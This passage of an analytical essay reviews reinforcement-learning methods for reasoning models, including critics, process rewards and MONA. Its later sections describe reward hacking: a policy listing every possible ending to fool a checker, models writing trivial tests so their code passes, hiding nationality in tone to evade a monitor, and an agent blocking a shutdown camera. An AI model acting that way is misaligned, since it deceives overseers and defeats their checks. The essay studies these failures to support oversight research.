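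The critic first learns from examples of such reasoning written by GPT-5. It then trains by reinforcement learning while the policy stays fixed. For an estimate $\hat v$ and a final reward *R*, the critic's own reward is

$$1 - (R - \hat v)^2$$

On average, this reward is highest when the estimate equals the true chance of success. An 8-billion-parameter critic had a mean squared error of 0.299 before any training, 0.137 after training on the GPT-5 examples, and 0.051 after reinforcement learning. A critic trained without the examples reached 0.056, so most of the first critic's accuracy came from learning from the policy's actual results. Accuracy improved with size for critics of this kind, but not for ordinary critics.

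The critic was also better at choosing between steps:

| Candidates | Ordinary critic | GenAC critic | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 71.1% | 50% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 49.2% | 25% |
| 8 | 20.4% | 33.2% | 12.5% |

The critic still chose the wrong candidate half the time when there were four to choose from, though noise in the reference values accounts for some of these errors. Its scoring scale is also coarse. In a 4,000-token response divided into 33 segments, on a problem with a 50% chance of success, the value typically changes by about 0.09 per segment, slightly less than the smallest difference the critic can express in one answer.

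The improvement in the policy was modest. After 200 updates, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks with GenAC and 50.2% with GRPO. Shan and colleagues later repeated the GRPO and VC-PPO runs with different random seeds, but they report only one GenAC run:

| Method | Runs | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3 | 50.0 | 49.5–50.2 |
| VC-PPO | 3 | 50.9 | 50.4–51.2 |
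| GenAC | 1 | 51.9 | – |

VC-PPO is the most informative comparison because it uses an ordinary critic with pretraining. GenAC's mean score is one percentage point higher than VC-PPO's, and all of that lead comes from the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC. On the other four benchmarks, GenAC was within half a point of VC-PPO's mean. GenAC's lead was still growing when training stopped, so a longer run might show a clearer difference.

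Shan and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate credit assignment, but they ran GenAC at lambda 1, where the critic is only a baseline. The experiment supports using accurate baselines, but it does not show whether the critic's judgements of single segments could guide a policy by themselves.

GenAC needs about 2.1 times as much computation per update as PPO. Including the critic's pretraining, the whole run takes about 4.5 times as much as GRPO, and Shan and colleagues did not test whether GRPO would catch up if given the same amount. GenAC has an advantage over VinePPO on long responses because its critic writes roughly the same amount about each segment wherever it occurs. Shan and colleagues estimate that its computation therefore grows in proportion to response length, rather than with the square of length as VinePPO's does. Scoring fewer segments, or training the critic on only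 some of its estimates, would reduce the computation further.

### A critic that adds up changes

An ordinary critic produces a separate estimate at every position, so small unrelated errors at neighbouring tokens can look like changes in value. TPPO makes the critic output changes instead. At each position *i*, the network produces a number $f(s_i)$, and the program adds up all the numbers so far:

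$$\hat V_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\Big)$$

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability. The first output sets the starting log-odds, and each later output shifts them, as in the formula for exact values. The critic still learns only from final rewards and needs no extra continuations.

Each output affects every later estimate, so its training signal combines the errors in all of them. With a cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the output at position *i* is

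$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}\big(\hat V_t - R\big)$$

If the response succeeds and the later estimates are too low, training raises the output. Neighbouring outputs receive almost the same signal because their sums differ by only one term. The critic must therefore learn to tell neighbouring tokens apart by comparing many responses, as an ordinary critic does.

TPPO's training gains were much larger than GenAC's. On seven mathematics benchmarks, with eight responses per prompt, Wang and colleagues report these averages:

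| Policy | PPO | GRPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |

With one response per prompt, TPPO scored 7.5 points higher than PPO for Qwen3-8B-Base and 10.1 points higher for Qwen3-4B. On five coding benchmarks, a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 72.2% with TPPO and 65.2% with PPO. The gain was smaller for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 19.9% with TPPO, 19.0% with GRPO and 16.3% with PPO.

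The PPO and GRPO baselines may have been weak, however. Qwen3-8B-Base trained with TPPO scored 25.8% on the 2024 AIME, 22.3% on the 2025 AIME and 85.4% on 500 MATH problems. Shan and colleagues trained the same model with plain GRPO, and it scored 26.5%, 22.9% and 87.2%. The setups differed, but TPPO's gain may have come partly from compensating for a setup in which PPO and GRPO learned poorly.

TPPO's critic was only slightly better than an ordinary one at judging the direction of change. Wang and colleagues trained three critics on the same fixed policy and compared their estimates with sampled success rates:

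| Critic | All nonzero changes | Changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| TPPO | 52.7% | 53.9% |

The critic's outputs, as reported in the paper, may explain this. The starting log-odds averaged −0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the critic began at a value of about 0.49 for practically every problem, easy or hard. Later outputs had a standard deviation of 0.002. In the response about 7¹⁰², the slip lowers the exact log-odds by 3.9. To match that drop over 20 tokens, the critic's outputs would have to average about −0.2 per token, more than 90 times that standard deviation. If these figures are typical, the critic's estimates drift over hundreds of tokens and cannot drop sharply at a mistake. Such estimates could still form a good baseline, and TPPO's estimates had smaller errors than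 PPO's at every position tested on AIME responses.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often each critic gave a score with the same sign as one based on sampled success rates. From the second checkpoint onward, TPPO's agreement was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than PPO's. They interpret this as better credit assignment, but their calculation makes that conclusion doubtful. At lambda 1, the score is $R - \hat V$, where $R$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. TPPO's estimates always lie between 0 and 1, so its scores are positive for correct responses and negative for wrong ones, and a critic that gave 0.5 for every prefix would produce the same signs.

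PPO's critic was not limited to estimates between 0 and 1. If it gave 1.02 for a prefix of a correct response, the score would be −0.02 and would count as a disagreement. Limiting it to that range would remove all errors of this kind without improving its judgement of any step.

When all 128 continuations have the same outcome as the original response, the reference score is exactly zero, and any nonzero score from the critic counts as a disagreement. This probably happened more often with PPO than with TPPO, which affects the comparison between them. At the last checkpoint, 51% of pairs of neighbouring prefixes in PPO's responses had identical sampled success rates, compared with 32% in TPPO's. Most of these pairs were probably at 0 or 1, where the outcome was already settled.

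Limiting the estimates does not explain the whole training gain. Wang and colleagues gave an ordinary critic the same limits and the cross-entropy loss, and it did better than standard PPO but worse than TPPO. TPPO with a squared-error loss deteriorated early in training. Since the main runs used lambda 1, the remaining gain most likely comes from a better baseline.

A smaller experiment provides some evidence that a critic's scores for individual segments are useful. Wang and colleagues trained the critics for 200 updates with the policy fixed, then trained policies with lambda at 1, 0.95 and 0. At lambda 0, each segment's score was the change in the critic's value estimate over that segment, and TPPO still outperformed PPO. A critic that gets the direction of value changes right only 54% of the time can be useful if it is right more often about large changes, which influence the update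 most. Random errors also tend to cancel over many responses.

### A critic that sees other attempts

Manvi and colleagues give the critic much more information with a method called in-context value learning. The critic reads the prefix it has to judge and up to 32 other attempts at the same problem, each marked correct or incorrect. The other attempts show what a correct answer looks like and where this policy tends to go wrong. Their average reward is also a good estimate of the value at the start.

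The other attempts must not include the response being scored. A critic given the final reward of that response can output it at every position, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. Manvi and colleagues gave another critic this information and trained it to copy their main critic's estimates. Its training loss fell to zero, but its estimates on new responses did not correlate with the main critic's.

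They trained the main critic on stored attempts by Qwen3-1.7B, with 32 attempts per problem. Its squared errors were less than half those of the ordinary critic:

| Part of the response | Ordinary critic | Critic with other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Noise in the reference values accounts for up to 0.03 of each figure. Accuracy improved with the number of attempts, and each doubling cut the critic's prediction loss by about 10%. In four examples, the critic's estimate changed at a recognizable event, such as a wrong formula in a counting problem or the correction of an answer from 1 to 1/2.

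The policy experiment is the most direct test so far of the estimation reading. Manvi and colleagues used the ordinary critic and the improved one to train the same model on 1,024 responses, at two settings of lambda:

| Critic | Lambda | AIME 2025 | MATH | AMC 2023 | Grade-school problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 9.5 | 72.4 | 45.6 | 80.9 |
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 17.3 | 78.9 | 55.1 | 83.8 |
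| With other attempts | 0.99 | 16.6 | 79.8 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 11.5 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 80.4 |
| With other attempts | 0 | 29.3 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 86.9 |

At lambda 0, a critic that estimated only the difficulty of each problem would give the policy almost no training signal. The training method, starting model and type of score were the same for both critics, so the 18-point difference on the AIME must come from their estimates. Better estimates of value changes should not have helped so much if those changes were the wrong kind of signal for choosing tokens.

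It is less clear why the improved critic made so little difference at lambda 0.99. Manvi and colleagues explain that a high lambda replaces the critic's local signal with the final reward. But at 0.99, most scores in a long response still depend on the critic's estimates over the next hundred tokens or so. Noise may be a better explanation, because even with exact values, a token's score at lambda 0.99 also includes the effects of later tokens. If all tokens have similar effects, the average squared score is about 50 times what it is at lambda 0, but the part due to the token itself is unchanged. With only 1,024 responses, the extra noise could hide much of the benefit.

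GRPO scored 19.0% on the AIME, but comparing it with the two critics is less fair than comparing the critics with each other. Both critics had learned from the large set of stored attempts, while GRPO apparently used only the 1,024 new responses. The program also selected these responses from problems with both correct and incorrect stored attempts, where there was something to learn.

The starting model also makes the size of the gain hard to interpret. Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode for reasoning at length, which Wang and colleagues switched off when they trained Qwen3-4B. If it was also off when training of the 1.7-billion-parameter model began, training may have partly restored an ability the model already had. A model without that ability might improve less, though this would not explain why one critic did so much better than the other.

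The experiment also did not test a full training run. Manvi and colleagues trained the critic once, computed all its estimates in advance, and kept them fixed while the policy made two passes through the 1,024 responses. In ordinary training, the policy changes over hundreds of updates, and the critic has to stay accurate as it changes. A critic that is accurate for the original policy may soon give wrong scores, and at lambda 0 the final reward does almost nothing to correct them. The experiment covered only one small model and mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

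The method would take a lot of compute for models that reason at length. GRPO also samples several attempts per problem, so some of the attempts would already be available, but the critic has to process them all. If each attempt had 16,000 tokens, 31 other attempts would take up about half a million tokens of context for every problem.

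## Whether the chance of success is the right guide

Better estimates of value changes can speed up learning, but even exact values only describe what the current policy would do. Shao and Cheng's fourth premise is that what the current policy would do can be a poor guide to what it should learn. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a similar argument to justify training a reasoning model without a critic.

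### Penalizing mistakes the model could recover from

Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, imagine a perfect value function and a choice between two next steps. One leads directly to the right answer. The other contains an error from which the model could still recover. This step has a lower value, so training on exact values would discourage it. They argue that the model may then never learn to recover from errors, whereas rewarding a correct final answer reinforces the whole response, including the error and its correction.

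But an exact value already includes the chance of recovery. In the problem about 7¹⁰², the value after the slip is 0.10 because the policy catches the slip only one time in nine. If it caught the slip eight times in nine, the value would be 0.80, and the slip would lower the value by only 0.05 instead of 0.75. The penalty shrinks as the policy gets better at recovering. With the actual policy, catching the slip raises the value by 0.80, the largest gain in the response.

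Removing the critic doesn't remove the penalty, because giving every step the same score also discourages the slip on average. The objection therefore applies to any method that raises the average reward.

The remaining argument is about practice. The policy can learn to catch slips only from responses that contain them. If 50 of 1,000 responses contain the slip, the policy catches it in five or six. If training reduces the slips to 5 in 1,000, the policy catches about one slip in every 1,800 responses. Losing this practice does no harm on problems where slips have become rare, but it could matter on harder problems, where mistakes are more common. Values computed on the training problems don't include the benefit of practice for those harder problems.

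The same difficulty applies to methods that the policy has not yet mastered. In the counting problem, the general formula works 5% of the time, while listing the cases works 40% of the time. If the policy lists the cases in nine attempts out of ten and uses the formula in the other, the formula's advantage is −0.315.

### Measuring progress with a second policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, add a bonus for steps that would help a different policy. They call this second policy μ a prover, and the bonus is the step's advantage when μ writes the rest of the solution. If π is the policy in training, the weight on a step in the average update becomes

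$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose μ solves the counting problem 80% of the time after choosing the formula and 60% after listing the cases, and chooses each half the time. Its value before the choice is 0.70, so the formula gets a bonus of +0.10α and listing gets −0.10α. The final reward still favours listing by 0.35, so the formula gets the larger total weight only if α is above 1.75.

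Using the trained policy's own advantages would make the average update larger without changing its direction. If μ is the same as π, the weight is (1 + α)*Q* − α*V*, and the second term is a baseline, which doesn't affect the average update. On problems the policy almost never solves, its own advantages are also close to zero at most steps.

Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own bonus, so the choice of μ can affect what the policy learns. In Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem, the advantages add up to the final reward minus a constant. If the training program also credited each step with all later bonuses, the bonuses would add up in the same way and push the policy in the same direction as the final reward.

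A second policy μ is useful only if it succeeds more often after some of π's likely steps than after others. A very weak policy doesn't meet this condition because it fails after all of them, and neither does a very strong one, which succeeds even after a step that only restates the question. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement from one idealized update. The bound rises with the variation in μ's advantages across π's steps and falls if those advantages tend to oppose π's own.

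One way to build a second policy is to sample *K* continuations from π and keep a correct one if any is correct. If π succeeds with probability *Q*, this policy succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *Q*)ᴷ. The table shows how well different policies would distinguish two possible steps in two invented cases.

| π's success rates after the two steps | Gap for π | Gap for best of 4 | Gap for best of 32 |
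|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 20% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.001 |

A stronger second policy makes differences on hard problems easier to see, but it hides them on easier ones. In experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models on MATH, best of 4 worked better than best of 2 or best of 32 for guiding a search over solution steps. For the 27-billion-parameter model, a 9-billion-parameter second policy worked better than the 27-billion-parameter model itself.

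Setlur and colleagues also ran a toy experiment with exact advantages under the second policy. π was rewarded only if its response contained an entire hidden sequence of tokens. With the bonus, π reached 100% accuracy within 350 updates, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective. This supports the claim that accurate values can guide learning poorly when success is rare. However, the second policy was a hand-built program whose strength the researchers could set, so the bonus also gave π information about the hidden sequence that π's own attempts did not contain.

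In their language-model experiments, Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict the second policy's advantages and used its predictions as the bonus. For models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, accuracy ended more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The trained 2-billion-parameter model also solved more of the problems that its starting version had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The second policy did not need to be stronger than the one in training. The best second policy for both models was a 2-billion-parameter model that they soon surpassed.

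Some of these gains could come from less noisy updates rather than better exploration, because the bonus also gives feedback at every step. A comparison with an equally accurate critic for π's own values would help separate the two effects.

Later work still uses bonuses for intermediate steps. Setlur also co-wrote *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Finetuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Shan and colleagues place among methods that add heuristic bonuses to the reward. Shan and colleagues prefer to improve the critic, because external step rewards change the training objective and a fixed scoring model is not updated as the policy changes. However, the second policy is meant to change what the policy being trained learns.

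### A useful step can be wrong

A value change measures how much a step helps the policy reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. Suppose the policy claims that the last two digits of powers of 7 repeat every ten powers, when they actually repeat every four. The false rule still gives the right answer, 7² = 49, because the exponent 102 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 10. Dividing by 10 is also easier than dividing by 4, so the policy might succeed 95% of the time after making this claim. The false rule would then raise the value from 0.42 to 0.95, an advantage of +0.53, compared with +0.43 for the correct rule.

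A correct step can also lower the value. For example, multiplying by 7 repeatedly is a valid method, but choosing it lowers the value because this policy usually makes a mistake when carrying it out.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen group (2025) found that this difference matters when researchers use sampled continuations to label steps as correct or incorrect. Like Gao and colleagues, they counted a step as correct if any of eight continuations succeeded. By this rule, the slip in the 7¹⁰² problem, with a value of 0.10, would count as correct 57% of the time. A sound step on a problem with a value of 0.05 would count as incorrect 66% of the time.

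Zhang and colleagues trained scoring models on these labels, on labels from a language model that judged each step directly, and on human labels. They tested the scoring models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. They also had each scoring model choose the best of eight responses, and checked whether the chosen response's final answer was correct.

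| Source of labels | Training examples | Score for finding errors | Accuracy of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labels | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The three models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. We would expect this if sampled continuations measure the chance of success and human labels measure correctness. However, the differences in answer accuracy are small, and simple majority voting, at 66.2%, did better than all three models. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, the model trained on sampled continuations accepted only 54% of fully correct solutions, against 95% for the model trained on the judge's labels. A likely reason is that continuations of hard problems often fail even after sound steps.

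The sampled continuations and the language-model judge agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of the data. Some of this disagreement comes from the difference between value and correctness, but eight continuations also give a noisy estimate, and the judge makes mistakes. A model trained on just the examples where they agreed found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

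The better measure depends on the purpose. Setlur and colleagues argue that process rewards should help the policy find right answers, even if it sometimes has to write trivial or incorrect steps. But a user who wants a proof, or who has to check the reasoning because nobody knows the answer, needs the steps to be correct.

### Whether rewarding answers teaches sound reasoning

Although a single wrong step can have a high value, training on final answers may still favour sound reasoning on average. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this for GRPO under an assumption they call the logic prior. The assumption is that a right answer is more likely after sound reasoning (with probability α here) than after flawed reasoning (with probability β).

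If a share *c* of responses has sound reasoning, the prompt's success rate is *p* = *c*α + (1 − *c*)β. With a large group of responses, the average GRPO scores are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

For example, if α is 0.9, β is 0.3 and 40% of responses have sound reasoning, the success rate is 0.54. Sound responses average +0.72 and flawed ones −0.48, even though the checker never examines the reasoning.

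The result concerns the average over all flawed reasoning, but the false rule about powers of 7 would gain probability on the 7¹⁰² problem, because it works there. The rule gives the right answer only when the exponent's tens digit is even. On a training set with many different exponents, it would succeed about half the time, and training would favor the correct rule. The assumption is most likely to fail when wrong reasoning often leads to a right answer, as with questions whose answers are easy to guess. Du and colleagues removed such questions from their training data.

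Wen and colleagues tested their account by reproducing the DAPO training of a 32-billion-parameter model and using an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to check the solutions. The share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from early in training. They also counted how many problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME the original and trained models each solved at least once in up to 1,024 attempts. The original model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew if only the final answer had to be correct, but the trained model stayed ahead if the reasoning also had to be sound.

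But training did not remove all the flawed reasoning. After 400 updates, the policy answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time, yet the median share of its correct answers that had sound reasoning was only about 0.7. The checker's errors affect this figure. GRPO can't improve these responses further because their groups no longer contain failures. An exact critic wouldn't help either, because if the policy always reaches the right answer, every prefix it visits has a value of 1, whether or not the last step was correct.

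### A better critic and a faulty reward

The same limitation matters for oversight when the reward has a loophole. Suppose the checker for the 7¹⁰² problem accepts any response whose last line contains "49". Powers of 7 can end only in 01, 07, 43 or 49, so a policy could list all four and always get the reward. For this checker, an exact value would rise from 0.42 to 1 once the policy had written the list, and that gain of +0.58 is larger than the one for the key idea.

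A more accurate critic would make this problem worse in one respect. At a low lambda, it could reinforce the move that exploits the checker from a single response, whereas a critic-free method might need many. It would also credit early steps that prepare for the exploit, even if they look harmless. Developers need to correct the reward or score steps by something other than their effect on the reward.

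### Whether a policy can exploit its critic

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn in *CAPO* that a policy can also learn to exploit errors in any auxiliary model that assigns credit, including PPO's value model. Shan and colleagues argue instead that critics resist exploitation even when they are imperfect, because value estimates act as a baseline and leave the average objective unchanged.

Both claims can be correct, depending on lambda. Suppose the critic raises its estimate by 0.10 whenever the policy writes "Let me double-check", although the phrase has no effect on success. The estimate returns to its correct level 1,000 tokens later. The phrase gets the undeserved rise at full weight and the later fall at a weight of λ¹⁰⁰⁰, so its average score is too high by 0.10 × (1 − λ¹⁰⁰⁰). For a response of 16,000 tokens, this gives:

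| Setting | Lambda | Undeserved score |
|---|---|---|
| Older PPO default | 0.95 | +0.10 |
| VAPO | 0.99875 | +0.07 |
| Qi and colleagues | 0.99984 | +0.01 |
| Shan and colleagues | 1 | 0 |

Shan and colleagues' claim is correct for GenAC, which they ran at lambda 1, and Xie and colleagues' warning applies at lower values of lambda. Even at those values, exploitation may not last, because a critic that keeps learning from final rewards can learn that the phrase doesn't help and stop raising its estimate. A fixed scoring model would keep rewarding the phrase.

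Xie and colleagues avoid value estimates by asking a language model to identify incorrect steps. In one version, every token of a correct response starts with a reward of 2, and tokens in an incorrect step lose 1. To reduce mistakes, the method can collect several judgements and penalize only the steps marked wrong in all of them. It outperformed the alternatives they tested on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

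Judging steps by their correctness also created a loophole. When the penalty for incorrect steps was too large, the policy learned to write many simple, correct steps without solving the problem. Its responses grew longer and earned more reward per token, but its final answers became less accurate. Xie and colleagues therefore gave the final answer more weight than the step penalty.

### Scoring steps by approval instead of outcomes

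If later rewards can't be trusted, training can ignore them. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose scoring each step by what an overseer thinks of it at the time. They developed the method to counter multi-step reward hacking, in which an early step earns little by itself but sets up a later one to collect an undeserved reward.

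Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the early step because it credits every action with the rewards that follow. MONA trains each action only on

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

where $r^{I}$ is the action's immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may think far ahead, but the training program doesn't pass any later reward back to the action. A step that prepares an exploit therefore gains nothing unless the overseer also approves of it.

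In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The training program checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output, followed by code that passed them without solving the task. MONA used the same rewards but didn't credit the tests with the later success of the code. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

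In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then made decisions from the rewritten text. In the constructed data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the text's tone. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the stated nationality sharply reduced the accuracy of its decisions. The model trained with MONA was unaffected by this change and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

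The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced that approval in the loan task with the result of a second, frozen model's decision, the trained model again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the frozen model responded to it. This matters for Setlur and colleagues' method, which also credits a step only with its own bonus but computes that bonus from a second policy's success. If the checker is faulty, the bonus can reward steps that help the second policy exploit the fault.

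Approval does not have to be perfect. In a third experiment, a simulated agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and could earn more by first blocking a camera meant to end the task after one box. Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval from the values of a policy that behaved as intended, then added noise. Even with a lot of noise, the agent could learn the task without blocking the camera, provided that training counted rewards over a suitable number of future steps. With too many steps, the agent learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) builds on this experiment by replacing the computed approval with classifiers trained to recognize intended and unintended behaviour, which is closer to what developers would have in practice.

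MONA does not prevent exploits that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. MONA also removes only the incentive that training creates for multi-step exploits, so a model might still attempt one for other reasons.

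The main drawback is that the policy can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Training on approval would probably have discouraged that move, whereas training on the game's result could reinforce it. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so the outcome is a safe guide. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most useful where outcomes are easy to fake and nobody can reliably judge an unfamiliar strategy. In January 2025, they thought it was probably unnecessary for existing systems.
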